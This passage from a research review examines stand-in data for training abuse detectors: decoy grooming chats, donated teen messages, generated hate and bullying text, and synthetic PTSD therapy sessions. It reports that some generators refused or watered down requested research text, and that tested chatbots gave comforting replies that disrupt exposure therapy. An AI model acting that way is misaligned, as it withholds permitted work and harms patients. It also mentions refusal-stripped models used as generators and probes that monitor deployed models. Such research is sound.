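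Decoys may also meet different offenders. Many of the victims in the sample already knew the offender, whereas decoys talked to strangers. This may be another reason why age and sexual history came up less often in the victims' chats. Because Perverted Justice published chats after a conviction, its archive leaves out people who became suspicious and stopped replying. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2024) compared police chats with real victims' chats and identified four themes that made offenders suspect an officer. Cautious offenders are presumably the most likely to notice these signs, so a detector trained on the archive has learned mainly from less cautious ones.

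A simple detector that flagged every chat mentioning the age difference would catch 95% of the volunteers' chats but only 35% of the victims'. A trained classifier would probably show a smaller drop because it uses many clues at once. Ringenberg and colleagues did not train a classifier on decoy chats and test it on real victims' chats, so their study gives a reason to expect a drop but doesn't measure it.

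There is also evidence that the offenders' side of decoy chats is fairly realistic. *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children's and groomers' talk* (Evans and Lorenzo-Dus, 2025) describes a 2023 comparison of the whole Perverted Justice archive with chats involving real children that UK police had shared. Lorenzo-Dus and her co-workers labelled the offenders' language in both with the same categories and found that the main tactics had very similar relative frequencies. This is compatible with the results from the 60 chats if most of the difference comes from what decoys say and what they draw out. A detector that reads only the suspected adult's messages might then lose less from training on decoy chats than one that reads both sides.

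Other researchers would struggle to check that comparison. The UK chats stay on a secure system that only the research team can use, and the team's agreement with the police prevents it from publishing detailed figures on the ages and genders of the people in them. The comparison also concerned the main tactics, and two collections can match closely on those while one lacks a rarer and more dangerous tactic.

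### Extortion

Chiang and Grant (2017), in *Online grooming*, divided seven Perverted Justice chats into "moves", stretches of conversation with a single purpose, such as building rapport or planning a meeting. They found no overt persuasion or extortion. In *Deceptive Identity Performance* (2018), they applied the same method to real victims' chats and found both.

The real chats came from one British offender, a man in his early twenties who had pleaded guilty to 45 charges related to grooming, blackmail and indecent images. Police had around 2,500 of his chat logs. Chiang and Grant randomly selected 20 chats of more than 100 lines, each with a different victim. He had used 17 false identities in them, sometimes several with the same child. Overt persuasion, such as direct commands and threats to end the conversation, appeared in more than half of the 20 chats, and extortion in fewer than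 half.

Chiang and Grant suggest that this offender used force because real children distrusted and rejected him. A decoy wants the conversation to continue, so an offender has less resistance to overcome. Another, simpler reason is probably that the extortion Chiang and Grant describe depends on a threat to share sexual images of the victim, which decoys avoid sending.

Seven chats are too few to establish that something is missing, and Chiang and Grant acknowledge that their offender may have been unusual. Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant therefore searched 622 decoy chats in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion* (2018) and found no extortion. If the search missed nothing, the rate of extortion in chats like these is very likely below 0.5%. Overtly persuasive language, which was absent from the seven chats, did appear in the larger set, but rarely.

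This is strong evidence about decoys, but it doesn't establish how common extortion is among real victims. The evidence for that comes from one man, whom a court had convicted partly for blackmail. It also doesn't contradict the finding that coercion was about equally common in all three groups of the 60 chats, because Ringenberg and colleagues counted milder pressure as coercion, whereas they point out that the earlier studies had looked at more overt forms.

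The archive therefore contains examples of pressure for training a detector, but none of blackmail. More decoy chats of the same kind would not fill the gap, because the way they are made leaves blackmail out. This differs from some other cases of abuse, which are missing from stand-ins because they are rare in the source.

The real chats were closer to the stings than some psychologists had predicted. They had expected decoy chats to progress unusually fast, but the British offender introduced sexual topics within the first 20 lines under 14 of his 17 identities. Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021), in *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, also studied conversations with real victims. They identified 72 tactics, which followed no fixed order and focused mainly on requests for sexual activity. A detector that relies on a long period of trust-building would miss offenders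 like these.

### Messages donated by teenagers

Teenagers can also donate their own messages, which gives researchers real conversations without going through the police. In *Instagram Data Donation*, Razi, AlSoubai and colleagues (2022) describe how they set up such a collection to study how to detect online risks. A study of unsafe sexual messages used 15,547 private conversations from the collection, 326 of which the young people had flagged as risky.

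Donated data have an advantage over decoy chats because the harmless examples come from the same people, on the same app, as the risky ones. A classifier then has to learn how a teenager's risky conversations differ from that teenager's ordinary ones, which is much closer to the task it would perform in use. The labels also reflect the judgement of someone who was in the conversation.

There are few risky examples. Reserving a fifth of them for testing leaves about 65. If the classifier catches 80% of those, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly ±10 percentage points. Splitting the 65 by type of risk would leave a handful of each. Some kinds of grooming may be missing because a teenager who still trusts the adult has no reason to flag the conversation. The flagged conversations can also involve other teenagers, so they are not a direct replacement for grooming chats.

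Consent is also only partly solved, since the other person in the conversation usually has no say. The same concern applies once a detector is in use. In Drexel University's account of the research, the team warns that many parental monitoring apps pass on most of what a teenager writes. The researchers recommend that a detector offer the young user a suggestion and leave the final decision to them, without automatically alerting or reporting anyone.

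Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets* compares the donated messages with the Perverted Justice chats. The researchers found that the language of adults posing as teenagers was very different from that of real teenagers and very similar to the offenders'. This may be because adults wrote both sides, but similarity within a chat is not enough to show that the "child" is an adult. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus found strong similarities between offenders and real children too, perhaps because offenders imitate the children they target.

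Virginia Tech gives no figures for either result and lists the paper as in preparation. The comparison is also confounded, because the decoys wrote in chat rooms from 2004 onwards to adults who later became defendants, while the teenagers wrote on Instagram to all sorts of people. Some of the gap probably reflects changes in slang and technology, though a detector for today's teenagers would have to handle those changes too.

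### Training on other kinds of manipulation

Another way to avoid using children's chats is to train classifiers on text from a different field. Grooming involves flattery, deception and pressure, and public datasets contain many examples of each. *Luring as a Proxy* (Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach, 2026) tested whether classifiers trained on such text could detect grooming without having been trained on any examples of it.

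Researchers collected 12 sets of manipulative or persuasive text, including advertisements, phishing emails, flirty messages, threats and posts from Mafia, an online game in which some players have to lie. For each set, they trained a copy of BERT, a small language model, to distinguish that text from ordinary conversation. They tested each classifier on 500 Perverted Justice chats and 500 ordinary conversations, so random guessing would be right half the time.

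The classifiers could read only 128 tokens at once, so Fan and colleagues cut each test conversation into overlapping windows and combined the results in several ways. A conversation counted as grooming under a majority rule if the classifier flagged most of its windows, and under an any-window rule if it flagged at least one.

Before training, Fan and colleagues measured how similar each set was to the Perverted Justice chats. They ranked the sets on each measure and gave 2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third and −1 for anything lower. The table shows each set's total points for meaning and topic, where the lowest possible total is −15.

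| Training text | Similarity in meaning and topic | Accuracy, majority rule | Accuracy, any-window rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flirty messages | 14 | 50% | 50% |
| Mental manipulation in dialogues | 1 | 82% | 75% |
| Posts from the Mafia game | −9 | 77% | 98% |
| Threats | −14 | 81% | 99% |
| Persuading people to give to charity | −14 | 94% | 56% |
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) | −14 | 43% | 6% |
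| Everyday persuasion | −15 | 39% | 2% |

Similarity to grooming chats in meaning and topic was a poor predictor of how well a substitute dataset would train a classifier. Flirty messages were by far the closest match, but the classifier trained on them did no better than guessing under any rule. Classifiers trained on threats, charity appeals and social engineering had accuracies of 99%, 56% and 6% under the any-window rule, although the three datasets had the same similarity score. Fan and colleagues conclude that toxicity and writing style matter more than subject matter. These are also only rough guides, since the classifier trained on charity dialogues did well under the majority rule even though those dialogues resembled grooming in neither toxicity nor style.

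The choice of rule also made a large difference, partly because false alarms accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the windows from ordinary conversations, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one window in 72% of 25-window conversations. An any-window rule therefore suits a classifier that rarely raises an alarm, while a majority rule suits one that makes scattered mistakes. A developer would need real labelled chats to know which rule to use.

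Accuracies of 2% and 6% are much worse than guessing and mean that the classifiers flagged nearly all the ordinary conversations and passed nearly all the grooming chats. Fan and colleagues call this label inversion and leave its cause open. The classifiers may have learned to recognise polished prose. Both of these training sets were machine-generated, as was one of the two sources of ordinary conversation, whereas the Perverted Justice chats are full of slang, abbreviations and spelling mistakes. The same difference could have inflated the best results, if a classifier trained on rough, informal threats had learned to flag any writing in that style.

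The test also covered little more than the opening of each chat. Fan and colleagues used at most 25 windows per chat, each starting 32 tokens after the previous one, which together span at most 896 tokens. They acknowledge that this misses later developments in long conversations, and that the chats are old and entirely in English.

The test's most important limit is that all its grooming chats were decoy chats. The 99% for threats shows that a classifier trained on one kind of stand-in for real chats can recognise another. It might do better on real victims' chats, because some offenders threaten real children in ways they never threaten decoys. It might also do worse, because a child doesn't keep asking an offender to be explicit.

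## Training abuse classifiers on generated text

Researchers can compare synthetic records with real ones more directly for hate speech and bullying than for grooming, because people post a lot of this abuse in public. In some experiments, a classifier trained on generated text does as well as one trained on real posts. In others, it barely does better than labeling every message as harmful.

### Rewriting real posts

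Rewriting has produced the best results. Casula and colleagues had Llama 2, a small open model, reword two collections of posts, either as a plain paraphrase or in a more informal tone. They trained the same classifier on each version and tested it on real posts from both collections and on HateCheck, a set of short texts designed to reveal particular weaknesses in hate speech detectors. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts.

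| Training text | Number of texts | Score on real tweets | Score on real posts from several platforms | Score on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 2,161 | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.519 |
| Tweets, paraphrased | 1,444 | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.508 |
| Tweets, made informal | 1,557 | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.470 |
| Original posts from several platforms | 3,013 | 0.540 | 0.791 | 0.338 |
| The same posts, paraphrased | 2,435 | 0.629 | 0.787 | 0.351 |
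| The same posts, made informal | 2,587 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.359 |

Classifiers trained on the rewrites performed as well as those trained on the originals when tested on posts from the same collection, although there were fewer rewrites. They performed better on posts from the other collection. Casula and colleagues suggest that this is because rewriting removes words that signal abuse in only one collection. For example, "CHEATER" was among the five strongest signs of abuse in the original tweets but not in the paraphrased ones. On HateCheck, however, classifiers trained on the informal tweets performed clearly worse than those trained on the originals.

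The rewrites also relied on the real data, because the classifier that screened out rewrites whose labels had changed was trained on the original posts. Between 14% and 33% of the originals had no rewrite because none of the attempts passed this screening. Nobody checked which posts these were, but they likely included borderline abuse, since human annotators had disagreed on many of the tweets.

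To test privacy, an annotator tried to find the source tweets with a search engine. The annotator found 60% to 62% of the tweets that were still online by searching for the original wording, but none by searching for the rewrites. This rules out the simplest attack, but it is little evidence that rewriting would protect someone described in a long account of abuse, where the events themselves can identify them.

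### Inventing whole conversations

Rewriting requires original records, which researchers often don't have for conversations between children. *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to invent cyberbullying chats. Its "authentic" chats were also a kind of substitute for real ones, since teenagers had acted them out in assigned roles such as bully, victim and supporter.

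A BERT classifier trained on the acted chats labelled 81.5% of unseen acted messages correctly. Accuracy was 75.8% after training on the best set of invented chats, 70.4% on GPT-4o's chats and 54.2% on Grok's. Macro-F1 fell further than accuracy, from 77.0 with the acted chats to 67.0 with the best invented set, because macro-F1 gives the less common harmful messages as much weight as the harmless ones.

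Kazemi and colleagues also kept the teenagers' messages and replaced only the human labels with a model's, which gave an accuracy of 79.1%. If the model labelled the invented chats about as well as it labelled these messages, poor labels account for roughly 2.4 of the 5.7 points lost, and the invented text accounts for the rest. The first version of *Synthetic vs. Gold* also tested partial replacement and reported that a mixture of acted and invented chats beat acted chats alone, but the later version omits that experiment.

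A follow-up, *SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025), again tested mixtures. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each wrote 40 group chats based on the same four scenarios the teenagers had used, and GPT-4o then labelled every message. The test again used acted chats, and there were only ten.

| Training chats | F1 for harmful messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Acted by teenagers | 68.2 | 80.7% |
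| Written by GPT-4o | 49.0 | 53.7% |
| Written by Grok-2 | 50.5 | 57.7% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 53.4 | 71.9% |
| Acted, plus GPT-4o's | 65.8 | 78.1% |
| Acted, plus Grok-2's | 67.7 | 80.6% |
| Acted, plus Llama 3.3's | 68.7 | 81.2% |

The classifiers trained only on invented chats did little better than a rule that gives every message the same label. Human annotators had marked 664 of the 2,192 acted messages as harmful, so labeling every message harmless would be right 69.7% of the time, and labeling every message harmful would give an F1 of 46.5.

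Adding generated chats to acted ones made little difference. The best mixture gained half a point, which is too small to mean much with ten test chats. Training on GPT-4o's chats also gave much lower accuracy here than in the earlier experiment (53.7% against 70.4%), so a generator that works well in one experiment may not work well in another.

### Inventing only the insults

A detoxification model rewrites an abusive sentence as a civil one. Training it requires pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one neutral. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, kept the neutral halves of an existing human-made dataset and had language models write new toxic halves. They used models with internals altered to prevent refusals. For a second version, they started from negative film reviews instead.

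They tested every detoxification model on the human-made pairs and gave each a joint score for removing toxicity, preserving meaning and writing fluently. The model trained on human data scored 0.481. Models trained on the synthetic pairs with the same neutral sentences scored 0.022 to 0.053 lower, or 5% to 11%. Those trained on the film reviews scored 0.119 to 0.159 lower, or 25% to 33%.

Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the insults. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. One generator, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The model trained on human data left 34 kinds of insult in its output, compared with 36 to 49 for the models trained on synthetic data.

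The paper's own figures support this explanation only weakly. Across the ten synthetic sets, the number of different insults in training has almost no correlation with the number left in the output (about 0.1, in the opposite direction to the one the explanation predicts). Qwen3-32B had the most repetitive vocabulary of the listed generators, but had the second-smallest loss when it worked from the original neutral sentences. For the film reviews, the scores for removing toxicity stayed close to the human baseline, and most of the damage was to meaning. Adding abuse to a sentence that is already negative often changes what it says, so the model learned from pairs whose meanings didn't match.

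### A large dataset that nearly matches

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put much more effort into variety. They had GPT-4o read hateful posts from 4chan's politics board and describe the kind of person who might have written each one. They added general descriptions of people from another collection and chose 2,285 descriptions that differed as much as possible. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each character gave positive or negative views of 34 groups, such as Muslims, immigrants or disabled people. Four of these models and two moderation tools voted on whether each monologue was hateful. The final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful.

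A small classifier trained only on this set had an average F1 of 77.5 on four public test sets, compared with 78.5 for Cardiff-RoBERTa, a detector of a similar type trained on 13 human-labelled hate speech datasets. A language model wrote the texts in one of the four test sets, HateBench, on which the classifier trained on synthetic text scored 88.9 and Cardiff-RoBERTa scored 82.7. On the three sets of human posts, the classifier averaged 73.7 and Cardiff-RoBERTa 77.1, so the gap is 3.4 points on human writing, compared with 1.0 overall. Nearly all of the 3.4-point gap comes from one set of tweets, on which Cardiff-RoBERTa scored 90.8, possibly because its training data resembled them.

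A loss of 3.4 points is small for a classifier trained without any real posts. The method still depended on real posts, which supplied the more hateful half of the characters.

### Where the losses come from

Many models refuse to write abuse. Zhang and colleagues sent the same 155,380 requests, framed as character studies for a novel, to each of eight generators. Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.3% of them and Llama 3.1 answered 99.2%. Refusals slow data collection, but they are easier to notice than a model that agrees and then writes something mild. *SynBullying* asked for realistic chats full of profanity, but a toxicity classifier flagged only 2% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 19% of messages written by teenagers. GPT-4o also gave the bullies fewer lines than the teenagers did (18% of messages against 29%) and the victim's supporters more (43% against 29%). Grok was too toxic, with 40%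 of its messages flagged.

The experiments show that generators soften abusive text, but not how much this harms a classifier's performance. In *SynBullying*, Llama 3.3 came closest to the teenagers' level of toxicity and produced the best training data, but the three generators also differ in many other ways. *ToxiGAN* (2026) hypothesizes that GPT-4 and Llama 3 had weaker results in its tests because they tend to avoid writing toxic text.

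An older experiment gives mixed support. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, found that adding generated text improved detection of condescending language but not of hate speech. They trained a version of GPT-3 on real hateful tweets and generated 42,540 new ones, but a classifier trained on the real tweets accepted only 1,521 of these as hateful. They suspect that GPT-3's safety training limited the hate it generated. However, for two of the other hate speech datasets, more than half of the generated hate passed the same check, and it still didn't improve detection. The check may also have removed good examples, such as unfamiliar kinds of abuse, because it discarded anything the classifier was less than 70% sure about.

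Developers can get around refusals by using models altered not to refuse, as Pletenev and colleagues did, or by fine-tuning open models. *ToxiLab* (2024) found that fine-tuning made the harmful text from open models more reliable and more diverse. Pletenev and colleagues still saw losses with models that don't refuse, so refusal can't be the only cause.

Narrow vocabulary seems to be a problem specific to insults, because generated abuse often varies its other words more than real abuse does. On a standard measure of lexical variety, the rewritten tweets scored 60 to 70 and the originals 52, while GPT-4o's bullying chats scored 76 and the teenagers' chats 56. A developer who checks only overall variety would therefore miss the repeated insults that Pletenev and colleagues found.

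There is less evidence about slang, misspellings and coded terms. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rare insults and non-standard spellings disappeared when a model rewrote toxic text, but that rewriting was meant to clean the text. Messages in the chats by Grok and Llama were about twice as long as the teenagers', which suggests that they had lost the clipped style of a group chat. No experiment here tested whether putting slang or misspellings back into generated text improves the classifier, so their importance for training is still a guess. The guess is plausible because people who want to avoid moderation have a reason to write in ways that a language model normally wouldn't.

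Rewriting a text can also make its label wrong. Of the rewrites that Casula and colleagues discarded, 95% to 98% failed because the checking classifier gave them a different label from the original. Some of these mismatches were probably classifier errors. For invented text, the label usually comes from a model. On the acted chats, GPT-4o marked 797 messages as harmful, and human annotators agreed on 548.

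Bullying adds a further complication, because GPT-4o used the whole conversation to label each message, while the BERT classifier was given one message at a time. "Nobody's saving you a seat" is cruel at the end of a campaign to exclude someone, but on its own it could be a joke. GPT-4o labelled about 35% of its own messages harmful, while a toxicity classifier flagged only 2%. The BERT classifier's training data therefore included many messages that were harmful only in context, which may be the main reason GPT-4o's chats trained it so badly.

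Finally, a classifier can learn the generator's style instead of the signs of abuse. In the paraphrased tweets, the five strongest signs of abuse included "individual" and "expressing". Angry people tend not to use these words on Twitter, and they probably come from Llama 2's polite way of describing an insult. Kazemi and colleagues saw accuracy above 90% on many held-out sets of invented chats, but no more than 75.8% on the teenagers' chats. The classifier trained on *PersonaHate* shows a milder version of this pattern, beating Cardiff-RoBERTa on generated text but losing to it on human text.

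*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates the worst case with an image classifier deliberately trained to be right about synthetic images and wrong about real ones. Tests on synthetic images alone could not reveal the fault. Ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier. Normally trained classifiers with higher error on synthetic images tended to have higher error on real ones, so synthetic scores still gave a rough ranking.

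### More examples or more kinds of example

Generating more examples soon stops improving a classifier trained on generated text. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared synthetic with human-labelled examples on several text classification tasks in many languages. Classifiers trained on either kind did about equally well up to around 100 examples. After that, more human-labelled examples kept improving the classifier, while the gains from synthetic ones levelled off. By 400 examples the gap was up to 5% in widely used languages and up to 10% in others.

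Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied when this levelling off happens. An activation probe is a small classifier applied to the numbers inside a language model as it processes a conversation. Probes need little enough compute to run on everything a deployed model does, and developers nearly always train them on synthetic conversations. Checkervarty trained probes to detect three things: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 sets of conversations from other sources.

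Some probes needed far more data than others. Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions.

Within a single kind of conversation, following instructions was no harder to learn than the other two purposes. Each test set represented one kind, and a probe trained only on that kind got halfway with a median of 7 to 11 generated examples for all three purposes. But a probe trained on one kind of instruction-following conversation and tested on the other kinds had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes conversations. A reply that wrongly refuses a harmless request has little in common with one that contradicts a document, so learning to spot the first doesn't help much with the second.

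This gives developers a way to estimate how much data they need. Let *K* be the number of kinds and *T* the average AUC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the rest. A mixed training set then needs about *R* times as many examples as a single kind would, where

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

If training the probe on any one kind transfers fully to all the others, *T* and *R* are both 1. If training on one kind doesn't help with any other, *T* is 0.5, the score for guessing, and *R* equals *K*.

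Suppose a helpline lists six kinds of coercive control, including tracking, withholding money and threats about the children, and each kind alone needs 10 examples to get halfway. If *T* is 0.98, *R* is 1.2 and the helpline needs about 12 mixed examples. If *T* is 0.60, *R* is 5 and it needs about 50. The formula gives a rough estimate, which was within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 14 cases with real conversations and 8 of 13 with generated ones.

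Generating more training examples doesn't make up for a lack of realism. Probes trained on real examples of a given kind reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on that kind, while probes trained on generated examples of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Having a model read some real conversations first and use them to write the generator's instructions raised the AUC by up to 0.23. Using a few real records to guide the generator can therefore help more than adding hundreds of synthetic ones.

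The three purposes behind these results did not include detecting abuse between people, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the results of Zhang and colleagues point the same way. They found that using eight generators instead of one raised the average F1 by 3.9 points when the number of training texts was fixed at 10,000. They also found that a classifier trained on about 2,000 texts about a single group did much worse on that group than one trained on the whole set (average F1 of 55.6 against 79.9). The whole set is more than 30 times as large, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of volume.

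A developer can only ask for kinds of abuse that somebody has thought of. Checkervarty's test measures how well the listed kinds cover one another, but it can't show that a kind is missing from the list. A list based on decoy chats, for example, would have left out extortion.

### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement is between results from rewritten text and results from invented text. A rewrite keeps the original's topic and human label, and a collection of rewrites keeps roughly the original mix of cases. A model that invents text has to supply the topics, labels and mix itself. Pletenev and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they used the same generators and tests throughout. When the generators worked from the original neutral sentences, the losses were on average about a quarter as large as when they worked from film reviews. The 184 posts that Chu and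 colleagues compared with their originals were also rewrites, and their close match fits this pattern.

The method with the better results therefore protects people least, because each rewrite still follows one person's post. Rewriting may be acceptable for a tweet that was already public, but it is a poor choice for a report to a helpline.

Average scores can hide a second source of disagreement, which is that results differ between kinds of abuse and between targeted groups. In the experiments of Casula and colleagues, scores on the collection the training text came from varied by up to 0.013 between runs of the same classifier. If a classifier missed all of a kind of abuse that made up 1% of the posts, the drop in its average score could be too small to distinguish from that variation. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, examined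 results by targeted group, with attention to neglected forms such as hatred of disabled or older people. They found that the effect of synthetic data could differ greatly between groups, and that simpler ways of varying the text sometimes helped more than a language model did. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average F1 was 79.9, but scores ranged from 67.1 for text about Asian people to 87.9 for text about immigrants. Differentially private generators add to the problem by losing rare cases.

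None of these experiments measured performance on live traffic. In several of the test sets a large share of the posts are abusive, whereas nearly all posts on a platform are harmless, so false alarms matter much more there. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abuse, and training on synthetic text raises its false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. On a test set that is half abuse, the share of flagged posts that are abusive falls from 98.8% to 97.6%. If one post in 200 is abusive, that share falls from 29% to 17%, and moderators have to read about 1.7 times as many posts to find the same amount of abuse.

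Synthetic data can cover new kinds of abuse that are missing from older collections of real posts. Zhang and colleagues tested this with posts about masks, vaccines, the US Capitol riot and other topics that arose after the older datasets. Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on real posts, had an F1 of 61.1 on these newer posts. After further training on 540 generated texts about the same topics, it reached 72.7. A platform could generate such texts within days of noticing a new target, long before it could collect and label enough real posts. But the training data of the models that generated the texts probably included a great deal about the pandemic and the riot. It would include much less about a form of abuse that only its victims have described.

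## Synthetic accounts of trauma, suicide risk and crisis

Therapy sessions and conversations with chatbots about suicide, unlike hate speech, are almost never public, and researchers who obtain such records rarely share them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports of people harmed while using chatbots. The written accounts are private, and other researchers can apply only for coded data, which might record that someone had a delusion but not how the conversation led there.

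An account of trauma describes what happened, where, and who was there, often alongside a diagnosis and treatment history. These details are much of what makes it useful, but they also make it hard to share. The records are also long, which makes the people in them easier to identify. A session of trauma therapy can last 90 minutes, and one person's chatbot history can contain tens of thousands of messages.

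Chatbot developers need these records because people already take such problems to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. Developers have to know how a model will reply when a user mentions suicide, and they can't find out by testing unsafe models on people in crisis.

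### The clinical case for synthetic tests

BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, argue that synthetic data suit these tests better than real transcripts do. They set five requirements. Test data should protect privacy, be easy to produce in quantity, be clinically valid, let the tester control what each case contains, and be available to other researchers. They rate four sources of data:

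| Source | Private | Scalable | Clinically valid | Controlled | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real therapy transcripts | No | No | Yes | No | Very limited |
| Role-play | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Moderately |
| Generated text, not validated | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Easily |
| Generated text, clinically validated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open access |

Only clinically validated synthetic data meet all five requirements. The two datasets that BN and colleagues put in this category are their own, and both concern post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

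*Thousand Voices of Trauma* contains 3,000 simulated conversations, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient repeatedly recounts a traumatic memory in detail until it causes less distress. The dataset covers 20 types of trauma and 500 invented patients, each with six conversations that run from early anxiety through peak distress to making sense of the event. The prompts followed clinical guidelines, and clinical experts checked how faithful the conversations were to the therapy. A second dataset, TIDE, has 10,000 two-turn exchanges with 500 invented people who have PTSD.

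The team gave four models 250 synthetic patient turns from *Thousand Voices of Trauma* and had three other models judge the replies. The replies nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, but many disrupted the therapy. When a patient was reliving a car crash, two of the models said that the patient was safe now and suggested a slow breath, and one of them also mentioned emergency services. Patients in this therapy need to stay with the memory and learn that they can bear it, so comforting them at that moment works against the treatment. The synthetic turns were enough to expose this fault without trying the replies on real patients, which would have been irresponsible.

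The same data are much weaker evidence of how often models fail in a crisis. Only six of the 250 turns fell into the most severe group, imminent risk, which the paper defines as acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For three of the four models, 22% to 33% of the ratings in this group were "appropriate". Three judges rated each model's six replies, so 22% is four ratings out of 18, and no clinician checked the ratings. A model had also sorted the turns by risk, and the paper's example from this group is a patient who is remembering a hostage-taking and is in no present danger.

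BN and colleagues also answer the objection that it is circular to test language models on text that a language model wrote. They reply that the generator worked under strict clinical rules, that experts checked its output against real sessions, and that the right answers come from diagnostic manuals and treatment guidelines, not from the generator. They compare synthetic tests to testing a new drug on cell cultures, which can catch a dangerous drug before anyone takes it even though cells are a poor imitation of a body.

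The point about right answers is sound, because a reply can break the rules of a therapy regardless of who wrote the patient's lines. But the generator still determines what patients say, so the test can't reveal how a model fails with kinds of patients the generator never produces. BN and colleagues seem to accept some of this. They propose combining synthetic scenarios with small samples of de-identified real transcripts, and having other people write adversarial tests independently. They describe passing a synthetic test as a precondition for clinical trials, not a substitute for them.

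### Real and synthetic therapy sessions

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025), compared 200 conversations from *Thousand Voices of Trauma* with recordings of 200 real sessions of the same therapy. The patients had agreed to take part in the research, but the recordings cannot be released.

Real sessions scored 0.99 and synthetic ones 0.98 on a turn-taking scale where 1 means that the speaker changes at every turn. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker, which forces the two speakers to alternate.

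Turns averaged 69 words in real sessions and 23 in synthetic ones. Within a session, the standard deviation of turn length was 136 words for real therapy and 19 for synthetic. A real patient may talk for several minutes and then answer the next question with one word, whereas the synthetic patients spoke in short paragraphs of more even length. Average turn length also varied less from session to session in synthetic therapy, by 1.7 words compared with 26.6 in real therapy.

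The paper overstates how closely the synthetic sessions match the real ones on clinical measures. It scores both sets on ten measures, such as emotional engagement and how the therapist handles avoidance, and treats very small *p*-values as evidence of a match. In this test, a small *p*-value is evidence that the two groups differ. Seven of the ten measures therefore show a clear difference, and the three without one include the fall in distress over a session. The test statistics fit samples of 50 sessions per group, not 200. Assuming 50 per group, one group scored higher on emotional engagement in 98% of all possible pairings of a real session with a synthetic one, so the two groups' scores on that measure hardly overlap.

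BN and colleagues also read the synthetic dialogues for breaches of the therapy's rules, and a licensed psychotherapist reviewed their findings. In one dialogue, the therapist takes over telling the patient's story. In others, the therapist starts reflecting on the memory before the patient has finished reliving it. These lines sound warm and fluent, and a reader without clinical training would probably approve of them. The researchers did not count how often the breaches occurred.

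### Synthetic chats and real counselling

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* compared its 240 synthetic conversations with HOPE, a public collection of real counselling transcripts. Judging from the test statistics, the comparison included about 212 HOPE transcripts. To create the synthetic conversations, the researchers drew 240 profiles from a US health survey, 80 for each of three levels of distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in each profile and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. A psychotherapist helped write the instructions for the simulated person to speak casually, keep private things private, and sometimes open up and sometimes pull back.

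To measure disclosure, GPT-5.4 read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and severity of depression. It found evidence for an average of 9.03 in the synthetic conversations and 9.11 in the real ones. The totals match very closely, but the attributes behind them don't. Seventeen of the 21 appeared at significantly different rates:

| Attribute | Synthetic conversations | Real counselling |
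|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Current or past mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Educational level | 28% | 60% |

The simulated people talked about little besides their symptoms, while real clients revealed more about their lives in passing, for instance by mentioning a husband or a college course.

The study also measured emotional volatility, or how much a person's tone shifts from turn to turn. It used a published list that scores thousands of words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). Software averaged the scores in each turn and measured how far these averages moved over the conversation. Average arousal and dominance were similar in the two collections, but the real conversations were far more volatile on all three scales. For arousal, the effect size means that a randomly chosen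 real conversation was more volatile than a randomly chosen synthetic one about 96% of the time. The synthetic conversations were less volatile even though the instructions had asked for shifts in mood.

Some of this gap may come from the measure, because synthetic turns were longer on average and an average over more words varies less. If words varied independently, the average for a four-word reply would have twice the standard deviation of the average for a 16-word one. The difference in turn length was only moderate, though, so it probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

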